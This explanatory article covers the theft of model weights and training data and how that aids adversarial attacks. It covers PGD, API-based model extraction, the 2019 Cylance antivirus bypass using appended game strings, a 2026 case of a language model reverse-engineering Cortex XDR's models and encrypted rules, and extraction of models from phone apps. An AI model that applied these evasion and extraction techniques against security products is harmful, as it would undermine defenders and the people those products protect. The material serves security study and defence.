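# Protecting stored training data and model weights from theft and use in adversarial attacks

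## How stolen weights and data help an attacker

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers fitted to examples rather than from hand-written rules. The developer collects the examples, called training data, usually with the right answer attached to each (a photograph and the word "castle", or a program file and the verdict "malicious"). An algorithm then adjusts the numbers, called model weights, until the model's outputs match the answers. The weights determine how the model behaves, together with its architecture, which is the plan for combining them with an input. The training data and weights are both stored as files, so anyone who can read those files can copy them.

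Companies and governments guard model weights and training data because they are expensive to produce and the data often contains private records. A less familiar reason is that either one helps an outsider make the model fail. An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a model misjudges it. For *Hacking AI*, a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2020) made one from a photograph of the university's Healy Hall. A common image classifier labelled the original a castle with 85.8 percent confidence. After Lohn made a series of changes too small for a person to notice, it labelled the picture a triceratops with 99.9 percent confidence. The attack took fewer than 20 lines of code and ran in about a second. An adversarial patch is a pattern that an attacker prints or wears to make a model misjudge what a camera records, such as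 a sticker on a road sign or a pair of coloured glasses.

Lohn's attack was quick because he had an exact copy of the model. Security researchers call this white-box access. The attacker has the architecture and weights, and can compute how changing each part of an input affects the output. An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs and see outputs. The US standards institute NIST (2025) also includes knowledge of the training data in its definition of white-box access, and uses "gray-box" for the cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but lacks the weights. NIST regards black-box attacks as the most practical kind and white-box attacks mainly as a worst case for testing defences. Theft matters because it gives real attackers white-box access.

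### A classifier with 1,000 inputs

The simplest kind of classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products to get a score. It gives one answer if the score is above zero and the other if it is below. Suppose there are 1,000 inputs, perhaps the brightness values of a small grey image, and some weights are 0.01 while the rest are -0.01. One image scores 0.3. An attacker wants the other answer and is willing to change each input by 0.05.

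An attacker who has the weights can lower every input whose weight is positive and raise every input whose weight is negative. If each weight has a size of 0.01 and each input changes by 0.05, each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. A thousand of these changes lower the score by 0.5, from 0.3 to −0.2, which flips the answer. The attacker can also calculate that any change over 0.03 per input is enough to flip it.

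Without the weights, the attacker might choose the direction of each change at random. About half the changes then raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. The typical net change grows with the square root of the number of inputs. Here it is √1,000 × 0.0005, or about 0.016, which leaves the score near 0.28 or 0.32. Removing the whole 0.3 by luck would take a net change some 19 times the typical one, which no realistic number of attempts will produce. Both attackers alter the image by the same amount and differ only in the direction they choose for each of the 1,000 changes.

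The gap widens as the number of inputs grows, because the effect of aligned changes grows in proportion to that number, while the effect of random changes grows only in proportion to its square root. A colour photograph 224 pixels on a side has 150,528 inputs, so a change chosen using the weights moves the score of such a classifier about 388 times as far as a typical random change. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) sets out the general argument and tests it on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. The model's error rate rose from 1.6 percent on ordinary images to 99 percent when every pixel was shifted by a quarter of its range in the direction determined by the weights.

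Deep neural networks, which pass an input through many layers of weights, are not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear around any given input for the same trick to work. Using their one-step fast gradient sign method, they got one network trained on handwritten digits to misclassify 89.4 percent of the altered images. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption directly and found evidence against it. An original image and its adversarial version lay on different linear pieces of the network's function, and the function bent significantly more along the attack direction than along a random one. The arithmetic above is therefore exact for linear models but only approximate for deep ones. The bending also suggests that an attacker should take small steps and recompute the direction after each.

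### Projected gradient descent

That is the standard white-box method, projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that researchers still use. Each step follows one rule:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

- $x$ is the original input, and $x^{t}$ is the altered version after $t$ steps.
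- $y$ is the correct label, and $\theta$ stands for the model weights.
- $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label.
- $\nabla_{x} L$ is the gradient: for each input value, how fast the loss rises as that value rises.
- $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only the sign of each entry, so that every input value moves up or down by the same amount.
- $\alpha$ is the size of a step.
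- $S$ is the set of changes the attacker allows, most often "no input value may move by more than $\varepsilon$". $\Pi$ is the projection, which pulls any value that has strayed outside that limit back to its edge.

The attacker finds the direction of change in each pixel that most increases the model's loss, nudges every pixel that way, trims any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats. The linear classifier's gradient has the same signs everywhere, so a single step of 0.05 gives the best attack. To force a particular wrong answer, as Lohn did with the triceratops, the attacker replaces $y$ with the wanted label and steps in the direction that reduces the loss.

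The weights $\theta$ appear in the rule once, inside the gradient. The attacker chooses the step size and the limit and already has the input and its label, so the weights are all that the attacker still has to obtain. Ordinary software can then compute the gradient by backpropagation, which takes little compute and is the same procedure that developers use in training.

The method's success also depends little on where the search starts. In their test on handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 and limited the change to each pixel to 0.3. To test the effect of the starting point, they restarted the search from 100,000 random points inside the permitted region for each of several images. The searches ended at many different altered images, but the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured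 from this that an attacker who relies on gradients alone will not do much better than PGD, though they could not rule out a rare input with a much higher loss that their searches had missed. If they are right, someone with a stolen file needs only a handful of attempts with textbook code to get close to the best result that gradients can give.

Newer variants of PGD add refinements such as momentum, which smooths the direction from one step to the next, but PGD is still used. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls it the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) studies how PGD evaluations behave step by step.

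### Working without the file

An attacker with only black-box access can still recover the weights of a simple model. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed how for models that return a confidence value along with the label. In logistic regression, a common linear classifier, the confidence is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+\beta)}}$$

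where $w\cdot x$ is the weighted sum of the inputs and $\beta$ is a constant. Taking $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$ undoes the curve and leaves $w\cdot x+\beta$. Every query therefore yields one linear equation in the unknown weights, and a model with $d$ inputs has $d+1$ unknowns. For the classifier with 1,000 inputs, 1,001 queries are enough, after which the attacker solves the equations and is as well placed as a thief.

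Tramèr and colleagues used queries to copy models that they had trained in their own accounts on Amazon's prediction service. One model took 650 queries and 70 seconds to copy, and another took 1,485 queries and about two and a half minutes. The copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. At Google's minimum price at the time for queries to a customer's model, 50 cents per thousand, copying the 1,000-input classifier would cost about 50 cents. The attack still works if the service withholds the confidence value, but it is more expensive. Their methods that used only labels needed up to 100 times as many queries.

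Large neural networks have far too many weights to recover exactly through queries. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) notes that one extraction attack needed 108,200 label queries to recover the 2,225 parameters of a small network. The paper instead uses 2,000 queries to train a substitute model, which has more than 100,000 parameters and only roughly imitates the target. The attacker has full white-box access to the substitute, runs an attack such as PGD on it, and then submits the result to the target.

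This works because of transfer, the success against one model of an adversarial example built on another. Goodfellow and colleagues had already observed that models with different architectures, trained on different subsets of the data, often misclassify the same altered input. *Practical Black-Box Attacks* offers a partial reason, which is that substitutes that transfer well tend to agree with the target on the signs of the gradient. The agreement doesn't have to be perfect. In the linear classifier, if a substitute has 900 of the 1,000 signs right, the 900 correct changes lower the score by 0.45 and the 100 wrong ones raise it by 0.05. The net drop of 0.4 is enough to flip a score of 0.3, as is the drop from any substitute with more than 800 correct signs. Because an approximate substitute is enough, a stolen dataset is useful even when the weights stay safe, since an attacker can use it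 to train a model similar to the target.

Against models with no special defences, transfer can be nearly as good as possession. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that, after 800 queries to each target, examples built on substitutes fooled a classifier hosted by Amazon 96.19 percent of the time and one hosted by Google 88.94 percent. Against a hardened model the two come apart. Mądry and colleagues trained an image classifier on adversarial examples to toughen it, a technique called adversarial training, and it then classified 87.3 percent of unaltered images correctly. They attacked it with seven steps of PGD computed on three different models:

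| Model on which the attack was built | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| A copy that had only ordinary training | 86.0% |
| An independent copy with the same hardened training | 64.2% |
| The target itself | 50.0% |

The ordinary copy was almost useless to the attacker. The second copy, roughly what someone could build with the training data and the recipe, made damaging attacks possible, and the weights themselves made even more damaging ones possible. A better-defended model thus gives an attacker more reason to steal it. An attacker may also want a model in order to cause a specific error. Lohn expected his doctored picture to fool other classifiers too, but thought it would be much harder to make them all label it a triceratops without having the models. Similarly, an attacker can use a substitute model to make a face-recognition gate fail, but needs more knowledge of the target to pass as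 one particular employee.

The owner of an online service can log each query an attacker sends, with the account and the time, and can cap the number of queries or block the customer. These measures offer limited protection, since a thousand requests may be normal traffic for one morning, but the owner can examine the log afterwards. Testing on a stolen model leaves the owner no such record, because the attacker runs every trial on a private machine. The owner may see nothing until the attacker submits the finished adversarial example. *Post-breach Recovery* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2022) points out that defences built for black-box attacks, where the attacker can only query the model, fail by design once the attacker has the model and the defence's own settings.

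The contrast is weaker when the model is stored and run on an edge device, such as a phone, camera, drone or sensor, instead of on the owner's servers. Anyone who has the device can keep feeding it inputs without the queries appearing in a log the owner can read.

### Comiter's warning of 2019

Most of this was in the technical literature by 2017. Comiter's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Harvard Kennedy School's Belfer Center in August 2019, was an early statement of it for policymakers, and perhaps the first to treat the theft of models and datasets as a security problem of its own. It ranks attackers by what they have. An attacker with the model can craft adversarial inputs using "simple textbook optimization methods". An attacker with the dataset can train a substitute, which Comiter calls a "copy model", and attack that. Below them are attackers who assemble a similar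 dataset, then those who see only the model's outputs, and finally those limited to trial and error.

Comiter stressed that a model is a file like any other, and that organisations did not treat it as a sensitive one. Stealing a file leaves the original in place, so the model goes on working and nothing is missing. Comiter also warns that a break-in for reconnaissance might not set off any alarm, and that an adversary who has developed an attack may save it for a moment of extreme importance. The owner may then learn of the theft only when the system fails.

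Theft does more damage when many systems share a dataset or model. Military datasets are slow and expensive to build, so the armed forces have a strong incentive to reuse one across many systems. Anyone who steals that dataset can look for inputs that defeat every model trained on it. An industry in which many companies rent one supplier's model faces the same risk. The weakness that adversarial examples exploit is also harder to fix than an ordinary software flaw, because it comes from the learning method and its dependence on data rather than from a mistake in the code that a programmer can correct.

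The claim about patching has held up reasonably well. Adversarial training does help, as the table shows, but a longer attack with full access still reduced the toughened classifier's accuracy to 45.8 percent. The training also lowered accuracy on unaltered images, where the same architecture reached 95.2 percent after ordinary training. NIST's 2025 review found that defences were still largely empirical, adopted because they seem to work and without the kind of proof that underlies modern cryptography. Retraining after a theft gives the owner new weights, but adversarial examples built on the old ones may still succeed because they can transfer between models.

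Comiter is less convincing on consequences. In his opening scene, a terrorist uses tape to disguise stop signs from self-driving cars and brings a city's traffic to a halt. Sixteen months later, Lohn used a similar case to argue that such an attack may fail. A car that also has radar or laser sensors, and a rule against crossing blind intersections at speed, may stop even if its image classifier misreads the sign. A stolen model is more useful to an attacker when the larger system relies on that model alone, and a malware scanner or content filter may have few other safeguards.

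Comiter himself notes that keeping a dataset secret helps less when an attacker can easily collect a similar one. Suppose a country trains a model to recognise an adversary's aircraft by their radar signatures and guards the data perfectly. The adversary can still record the same signatures from its own aircraft and train a substitute model.

He first recommends that organisations protect their "soft" assets as they protect passwords: datasets, models, and details such as the settings used in training. For critical systems, they should not share data by default, and should give written reasons for any exception. They should encrypt what they store, send it only over encrypted or classified networks, and watch the storage systems for intruders. Because some thefts will still succeed, they should also keep a map of which systems depend on which datasets and models, so that after a breach they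 know at once what else is exposed. They should have a plan for replacing or retraining those systems. He acknowledges that restricting access could hinder outsiders who check models for bias, since they often rely on published data and models, and he suggests giving access to a trusted auditor instead.

Attackers can also steal models from edge devices, such as drones and cars. Developers put models on these devices because an enemy may jam a drone's radio link and a car cannot wait for a distant server to reply. But a drone can crash in enemy territory, and anyone can buy a car, take the model from its on-board computer and use it to prepare attacks on every other car of the same type. Comiter asks that captured or purchased devices resist examination and disassembly, and expects encryption to play an important part. However, a device that runs an encrypted model must also be able to decrypt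 it, so the device holds both the encrypted file and the means to decrypt it.

### Theft, tampering and the basic protections

Comiter's report also covers data poisoning, which is easy to confuse with theft. An intruder who reaches a dataset may add mislabelled or doctored examples so that the model learns something false. An intruder can also tamper with a weights file. In computer security, tampering is a loss of integrity because the file is no longer what its owner made. Theft leaves the file intact but gives someone else a copy, which is a loss of confidentiality. NIST also counts the use of an adversarial example as an integrity violation because it makes the system misperform, even though the theft that prepares for it changes nothing. NIST notes that read-only access to data or weights may still be crucial for stronger white-box attacks.

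Theft and tampering call for different safeguards. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, exposes any later alteration, and a digital signature shows who approved a given version. Neither reveals that a file has been copied. Much official guidance focuses more on tampering than on theft. The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), issued with the FBI and partners in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, examines three risks in depth: the data supply chain, poisoned data, and drift, the gradual change of real-world inputs away from the training data. Its general list of good practices also includes measures that hinder theft.

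Encryption is the most familiar protection. Encryption at rest scrambles a file in storage, so that a person who takes the disk or copies the file without the key gets nothing usable. The NSA recommends AES-256, the common industry standard. Encryption in transit does the same for a file moving between machines, for instance when a company sends new weights to its cameras. Neither protects the weights while the model is running, because a processor normally computes on unencrypted numbers. The software must first decrypt the weights into memory, where an intruder who controls the machine can read them. Encryption in use is meant to prevent this. Some methods compute directly on scrambled values, though this often takes much more computing time.

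Access control determines which people and programs may open a file. It limits the number of accounts worth stealing, and its records may show who read what. It does little against an intruder who has taken over an account with permission. Shan and colleagues list deceptive emails to employees among the usual ways into a server.

A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor meant to keep code and data secret even from the machine's owner. The weights arrive encrypted, the protected area decrypts them and runs the model inside, and the rest of the machine receives only the output. This is especially suited to edge devices, where the person holding the hardware may be the attacker. However, side channels, which are physical traces of computation such as power use or radio emission, can reveal secret values. Even a perfect trusted execution environment would leave black-box access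 open, because the model still has to return an output for every input it receives.

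## Antivirus models taken from the installed product: Cylance in 2019 and Cortex XDR in 2026

Antivirus software, like the software in a drone or a car, runs on a machine that its maker does not control. It has to classify a file before the file opens, sometimes with no connection to a server, so the vendor installs the model and everything needed to run it. Anyone who buys a licence gets a copy of the model. In July 2019 two researchers at Skylight Cyber, a security company in Sydney, showed what an attacker could do with such a copy.

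They chose CylancePROTECT, the main product of Cylance, which BlackBerry had bought that year for $1.4 billion. Traditional antivirus products rely on signatures, patterns of code or data found in known malware, and their makers have to keep sending out new ones. CylancePROTECT relied mainly on a neural network. According to Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019), Cylance had trained the network on about a billion harmful and harmless files and retrained it only every six months or so.

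### How Skylight took the engine apart

Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how the researchers began by switching on the product's detailed logging, which recorded a score for each file from −1,000 (most malicious) to +1,000 (most benign). A slightly altered copy of Mimikatz, a well-known tool for stealing Windows passwords, scored −852.

They then studied the program's code and found the model inside one of its component files. Cylance had encrypted the model, but the product had to decrypt it, so the researchers could read the algorithm and key in the code. At first they worked without the key, using a small program that called Cylance's own scoring component and gave it the encrypted model file. The component returned −0.852764 for the altered Mimikatz, which matched the log. They could then score any file privately and pause the calculation at any point to inspect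 it.

The engine begins by measuring properties of the file, such as its time stamp, its internal layout and the text strings it contains, and compares them with stored values. It checks the time stamp, for example, against 3,523 date ranges. The result of each comparison raises or lowers some of the entries in a list of 7,000 numbers, called features. Three tables of weights then turn the 7,000 features into 256 numbers, those into another 256, and those into a single score. (Cylance's chief scientist, Ryan Permeh, told Vice that the engine looked at 4 million features. Skylight's guess was that the company had started with a far longer list and kept the most useful ones.)

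Those tables hold about 1.86 million weights, which Skylight got by buying the product. The query-based extraction attack mentioned earlier would need about 90 million queries to extract that many, if the number of queries grew in proportion to the number of weights.

### One video game

A separate mechanism could override the network's score. It held a few dozen reference points, each representing a family of programs that Cylance had marked as safe or harmful. A file close enough to one of these points received that family's label. Skylight suspected that Cylance had added the reference points to correct mistakes on particular programs. The researchers considered disguising malware as a member of a safe family, but that would have required matching thousands of features, some very hard to change.

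The list was also useful because its entries had names, and one was the name of a popular online game. The researchers reasoned that if Cylance had once needed an exception for the game, it might later have retrained the main network to recognise the game as safe, and the network might now too readily classify similar files as safe. They had also noticed that many features depended only on which text strings a file contained, and strings are easy to add.

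The model stored only hashes of these strings, so the researchers could not read the helpful ones from it. They bought the game, copied about 5 megabytes of text from its main program, and appended it to the altered Mimikatz, which raised the score from −852 to 999. They then hashed the game's strings and kept only those that matched an entry in the model, which cut the addition to 60 kilobytes without losing the effect.

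Skylight did this without computing a gradient. PGD is for attacks in which every change must stay small, whereas altered malware only has to keep running. Text appended to a program does not change what the program does, so the attacker can add as much as the scanner will accept. White-box access helped Skylight mainly by showing where the model was weak and which program to buy.

The same 60 kilobytes worked on nearly every file because the game's strings affect the network's first layer in a consistent way. Each of the 256 numbers in that layer starts as a weighted sum of the features, and the strings shift those sums in roughly the same direction whatever else is in the file, much as the aligned changes did in the linear classifier with 1,000 inputs. If the shift is larger than the contribution from the malicious features, the network classifies the file as safe. Adversarial changes to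 a photograph usually have to be computed separately for each picture, whereas Skylight could reuse one block of text. In the tests that Vice reported, the score of WannaCry, the ransomware that disrupted hospitals around the world in 2017, rose from −1,000 to 545.

Skylight ran modified malware on virtual machines protected by the full product, and none of the product's defences stopped it. Permeh said that CylancePROTECT also used signatures and hand-written rules, but that the AI took precedence.

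### Disputed success rates

Skylight published on 18 July 2019. Two weeks later the CERT Coordination Center, which publishes warnings about software flaws, issued Vulnerability Note VU#489481. The note, CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), gives one success rate of approximately 85 percent and another of 50 percent, which came from Cylance. They are easier to compare beside the samples behind them:

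| Who gave the figure | Files tested | Share that passed as benign |
|---|---|---|
| Skylight Cyber | The ten leading malware families of May 2019, as listed by the Center for Internet Security | 100% |
| Skylight, as reported by Vice | 384 malicious files from online collections, strings added once | about 84% |
| Skylight Cyber | The same 384 files, strings added several times | 88.54% |
| CERT Coordination Center | "Malicious files tested", with no number given | approximately 85% |
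| Cylance, as reported by CERT Coordination Center | Internal testing, with no sample described | 50% |

The figures near 85 percent probably all come from Skylight's test of 384 files. SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* gives the rate as "over 83%", and 321 or 322 successes out of 384 would fit both that figure and Vice's 84 percent. CERT did not describe a test of its own and seems to have rounded the same result.

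Cylance's 50 percent figure is harder to assess because the note does not specify which files the company used or how it altered them. The company may have tested different malware, or added the strings only once. The gap between the two rates matters less than it seems to, because an attacker with a copy of the engine can score altered files in private and send only one that passes. CERT concluded that even unsophisticated attackers would need little effort to find a successful bypass at either rate.

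BlackBerry Cylance (2019) also objected to the word "universal". It described the flaw as a way around one of the product's anti-malware components "in certain circumstances". The bypass failed on some of the 384 files, which supports that objection. The company's suggestion that other components would compensate fits less well with Skylight's tests on running machines, though Skylight did not say how many files it tested that way.

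### Cylance's fix and CERT's doubts

Cylance had a fix ready by 21 July, three days after the disclosure. It had three parts:

- The parser, which reads a file and extracts its features, now checks for signs that someone has manipulated them.
- The model now detects when certain features carry a disproportionate share of the weight.
- Cylance removed the features that were easiest to tamper with.

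These changes address the attack fairly directly, because a few features outweigh the rest in a file with 60 kilobytes of a game's text added to the end, perhaps several times over. Skylight's chief executive, Adi Ashkenazy, expected a proper fix to take longer. He told Vice that the bias existed because Cylance had been flagging games as malware, and that retraining the model without bringing back those false alarms "can't be that simple". Permeh, who had designed the engine, conceded that the company might have "overestimated the goodness" of some attributes of harmless files.

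That September, BlackBerry Cylance's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) announced that the updated product had caught every altered file in a test by SE Labs, an independent testing company. SE Labs used Skylight's technique and some others. Cylance had requested the test, and its announcement does not say how many files SE Labs tested or whether the testers had taken the new model apart as Skylight had the old one. The result is good evidence that the original trick no longer worked on the business edition, but weaker evidence about what someone could do after another week with the new files.

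The home edition took longer to fix. In an update on 7 September, seven weeks after the disclosure, Skylight Cyber wrote that the bypass still worked there, and published the name of the game and the list of strings. Skylight had not warned Cylance in July either. *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* (Loeb, 2019) called this completely irresponsible. Ashkenazy defended the decision by saying that he and his colleague did not regard the bypass as a software vulnerability.

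The CERT Coordination Center thought the patch would stop the published strings from working and make similar tricks harder to find, but it did not expect an easy solution. It saw the flaw as an example of a common weakness in machine learning, relying too heavily on specific details. Removing the most easily manipulated features still left thousands of others, which CERT thought "almost certainly" gave an attacker enough freedom. Skylight's method of recovering features would probably work on other companies' products too.

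CERT based this on an analogy with neural networks of a similar structure, which researchers had already fooled in face recognition and self-driving cars. Executable files have strict formats, which might have left an attacker less room to make changes than a photograph does, and CERT said it knew of no public evidence on that point. It advised developers to test their models with standard adversarial-example software and to keep signatures and rules alongside the models.

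### Cortex XDR, taken apart by a language model

Seven years later, Adam Chester of the security company SpecterOps did something similar to Palo Alto Networks' Cortex XDR, and left most of the work to an AI model. Cortex is an endpoint detection and response (EDR) product. It scans files as antivirus software does, but also watches what programs do and reports suspicious behaviour.

Chester (2026), in *Accelerating EDR Evasion with LLM-Driven Analysis*, used OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber and later GPT-5.5-Cyber, versions adapted for security work. He gave the model a copy of the installed product and access to Binary Ninja, a tool that translates compiled programs into a form people can read. Language models often abandon open-ended tasks too soon, so a short script restarted the model whenever it stopped. Each new run began with notes from earlier runs on findings, progress and interesting places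 in the code. Chester used only this loop, not a team of specialised agents.

The AI recovered seven machine-learning models from the product, all of them tree ensembles rather than neural networks. A decision tree applies a series of tests to a file's features and ends at a number. The product adds up the numbers from all its trees and uses the logistic function to convert the total into a score between 0 and 1.

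Chester published details of four of the models. If a score above the threshold means "malicious", as is usual, an attacker can invert the curve to find the total a file has to stay below. The last column gives that total.

| Type of file | Features | Threshold | Total at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows programs | 22,977 | 0.88 | 1.99 |
| PowerShell scripts | 26,142 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| VBScript files | 707 | 0.27 | −0.99 |
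| JavaScript files | 9,355 | 0.75 | 1.10 |

The AI also wrote code that ran the recovered models outside the product. To score Windows programs, this code loaded Palo Alto's feature-extraction component and then the model, much as Skylight had called Cylance's scoring component. Chester ran it on two sample files and got clearly different scores. An attacker could use the same set-up to test altered malware offline.

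Chester did not report doing so. The post contains no altered malware that got past the seven models, so it gives no evasion rate to compare with Skylight's 88.54 percent. The Cylance result also can't be assumed to hold for Cortex. A tree's output stays flat until a feature crosses one of its cut-off points and then jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has nothing to follow. The AI's report recommended changing the features that the trees examine rather than a file's raw bytes. This advice is plausible, and Skylight's attack followed the same principle, but Chester did not measure how well it works on Cortex.

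The evasion Chester did demonstrate involved a hand-written rule. Cortex normally blocks attempts to export the part of Windows that stores password data, but the decrypted rule contained an exception. When Chester made the export fit that exception, the product raised no local alert. He also tested the recovered rules by adding a piece of text they listed to a harmless program, which triggered the alert he expected.

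### Keys stored beside the encrypted files

Palo Alto had encrypted many of these rules. One collection, whose inventory listed 6,358 entries, used AES-128. The behavioural rules used AES-256, which the NSA recommends for stored data. The strength of the cipher made no difference, because the product also contained what was needed to decrypt the rules. It built the key for the behavioural rules from one value inside the program and another in a readable configuration file. The AI found both values and worked out how to combine them.

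Researchers at InfoGuard, another security company, had already decrypted the behavioural rules in an earlier version of Cortex XDR. *Decrypting and Abusing Predefined BIOCs in Palo Alto Cortex XDR* describes how they watched the product decrypt the rules and then reconstructed the key, which seemed to be the same for all customers. The rules contained an exception that switched off about half of the behavioural detections for any process that met one trivial condition.

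InfoGuard reported the problem in July 2025. Palo Alto asked for more than the usual 90 days and delivered a fix in February 2026. The fix removed the broad exception and slightly changed how the product assembles the key. The old key stopped working, but one of the ingredients stayed the same. InfoGuard evidently read the new rules, since it confirmed that the exception was gone. By the end of June, Chester's AI had decrypted a rule file labelled for the new version.

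That exchange is the closest thing to a Palo Alto response to Chester's findings, since his post includes no comment from the company. It also gives a rough idea of how much protection the encryption provided. Changing the key made some extra work for attackers, while removing the exception meant they could no longer use it even if they read every rule. InfoGuard warned that narrower exceptions remained, and Chester's demonstration supports this.

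Encrypting a file and shipping the key with it therefore does little more than delay an attacker, though it stops someone who copies only the file or can't reverse-engineer programs. A vendor could have the product fetch the key from a server each time it starts, but the decrypted model would still be in the memory of the customer's computer. An attacker may not need the key, as Skylight found when it let Cylance's component open the model. Makers of phone apps have the same problem.

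### How much labour AI has saved

How long hidden logic protects a product depends on how long the analysis takes. Elze (2026), in *The Defensive Stack is Exposed*, calls such protection "temporary friction". He reports that his company, TrustedSec, used language models to help examine five commercial endpoint products, and that work that had taken skilled people weeks now took days. TrustedSec used the models for mapping and summarising, while a person checked the results. The same procedure worked on different vendors' products with only minor changes.

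This is credible testimony from practitioners, but neither TrustedSec nor SpecterOps ran a controlled comparison. Elze does not name the five products or give hours for each, and Chester does not say how long his loop ran or what it cost. Human researchers did not always need weeks, either. Ashkenazy told SearchSecurity, in *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, that the whole Cylance project took about one week, including the blog post, and the researchers said they were not experts in AI. The clearer change is in how many products one person can study at once. Chester says SpecterOps has put every major EDR product through the same process and now has their extracted rules and models, though he documents only Cortex.

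Vendors can respond by making their code harder to read. Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding* describes tests in April 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, tried to solve programs that the researchers had scrambled. The model could defeat various levels of scrambling, but heavy scrambling greatly increased the time and computing cost. The researchers also used AI to develop countermeasures quickly and cheaply, some of which exploited the limit on how much text a model can consider at once. These measures make extraction slower and more expensive but don't prevent it, and the added time and expense will keep changing as models improve.

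Vendors can also use the same AI tools on their own products, with the advantage of having the source code. Elze accepts this but thinks attackers will still move faster, because a vendor must test a change and release it in stages, while an attacker can use a discovery within days. Palo Alto's seven-month delay is consistent with this view, but Cylance took only three days, at least for its business customers, so the delay depends partly on how urgently a company treats the problem.

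### Detection on remote servers

Chester cautions against dismissing these products. He argues that detection on the computer is only a fraction of what an EDR provides, because the software also constantly sends records to remote servers for analysis. An attacker who has extracted the local models and rules does not have the ones on the servers, which may still detect malware from its later behavior even if it passes every local check.

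This limits what the Cortex extraction achieved, and Chester's successful export shows only that no local detection fired. But the servers can analyse only what the computer sends them. Elze found that several of the products he studied had legitimate operating states, such as maintenance modes, in which they relaxed their protection against tampering or stopped sending some records. Anyone who reads the installed software can learn how to reach those states. He advises customers to also collect raw records from other sources, and to use the systems that manage user accounts, which do not depend on the endpoint product, to watch for stolen logins.

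## Models extracted from phone apps

Like CylancePROTECT, a phone app that runs its own model gives a copy of the model to everyone who installs the app, and the app is often free. Developers accept this because a model on the phone works offline, answers quickly and keeps the user's photographs and voice off the network. Many of these models are used for security. They read identity cards, recognise faces and check that the camera is pointing at a live person rather than a photograph (liveness detection).

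### Two ways to take the model

An Android app is a compressed archive containing program code, libraries and a folder of other files. The model is usually a file in that folder, which holds the architecture, the weights and a description of the inputs and outputs. The file is often recognizable by its extension, which is ".tflite" for Google's TensorFlow Lite format and ".mlmodel" for Apple's Core ML format. An attacker can unpack the archive with a free tool and copy the file.

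Some developers give their model files less obvious names, so *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) also searched each app's libraries for words such as "CNN" and "LSTM", which point to machine-learning code. To find out which models were encrypted, it measured each file's entropy, which is highest when all byte values are equally common. Encryption makes a file look random, with an entropy close to the maximum of 8 bits per byte. Unencrypted models typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5, and the paper set the cut-off at 7.99.

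Encryption defeats a simple file search, but the app has to decrypt the model into the phone's memory before running it. An attacker can run the app on their own phone under Frida, a free tool that inserts code into running programs. Sun and colleagues used Frida to copy each large block of memory just before an app released it. By the time an app releases the block that holds the model, it has decrypted the whole model there, and apps seldom wipe the block first. The program kept blocks that contained typical layer names, such as "conv1" and "relu", or that were the same size as the encrypted file. This method captured 12 of the 15 extracted models that the paper lists.

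Extra encryption did not help the developers who tried it. One loan app encrypted each of its models, packed them into an archive and encrypted the archive too, but the decrypted models still appeared in memory. A malware detector left its model readable but encrypted the list of more than a thousand features the model takes as input. The researchers intercepted the decryption step and recovered the list.

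### Measurements from 2019 to 2023

In their survey *SoK*, Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) trace this kind of measurement to a 2019 study by Xu and colleagues, who searched 16,500 apps from Google Play and extracted 211 models. Only 19.2 percent of those models were encrypted.

Sun and colleagues collected 46,753 apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores. They found 1,468 that ran models on the phone, and 602 of these, or 41 percent, did not encrypt their models. Only 26 percent of the machine-learning apps from Google Play encrypted their models, compared with 66 percent of those from 360 Mobile Assistant, a Chinese store. The unprotected share was higher when counted by model, at 4,254 of 6,522, or 65 percent, although the paper reports 77 percent.

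The researchers tried to extract encrypted models from 82 apps. In 53 of these they never got the model to run, often because the app required a local phone number or bank account. They extracted models from 18 of the other 29, which is 62 percent (the paper gives 66). So the attack usually worked once a model was running, but it succeeded on only 22 percent of all 82 apps. A determined attacker would probably do better, because the researchers deliberately kept their tools simple and an attacker targeting a particular bank can open an account there.

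Deng and colleagues automated more of the work with a tool called AdvDroid. According to Nayan and colleagues, it finds the code that calls the model, works out which taps on the screen lead to that code, and copies the model from memory after it loads. Nayan and colleagues still conclude that memory extraction does not work on a large scale. Slides from the same project report a later search of about 210,000 app packages from 2020 to 2023 that found 16,500 model files, but only 3,000 different ones. Reading unprotected files still worked well, but the memory tool often failed to attach to an app or to recognise the model.

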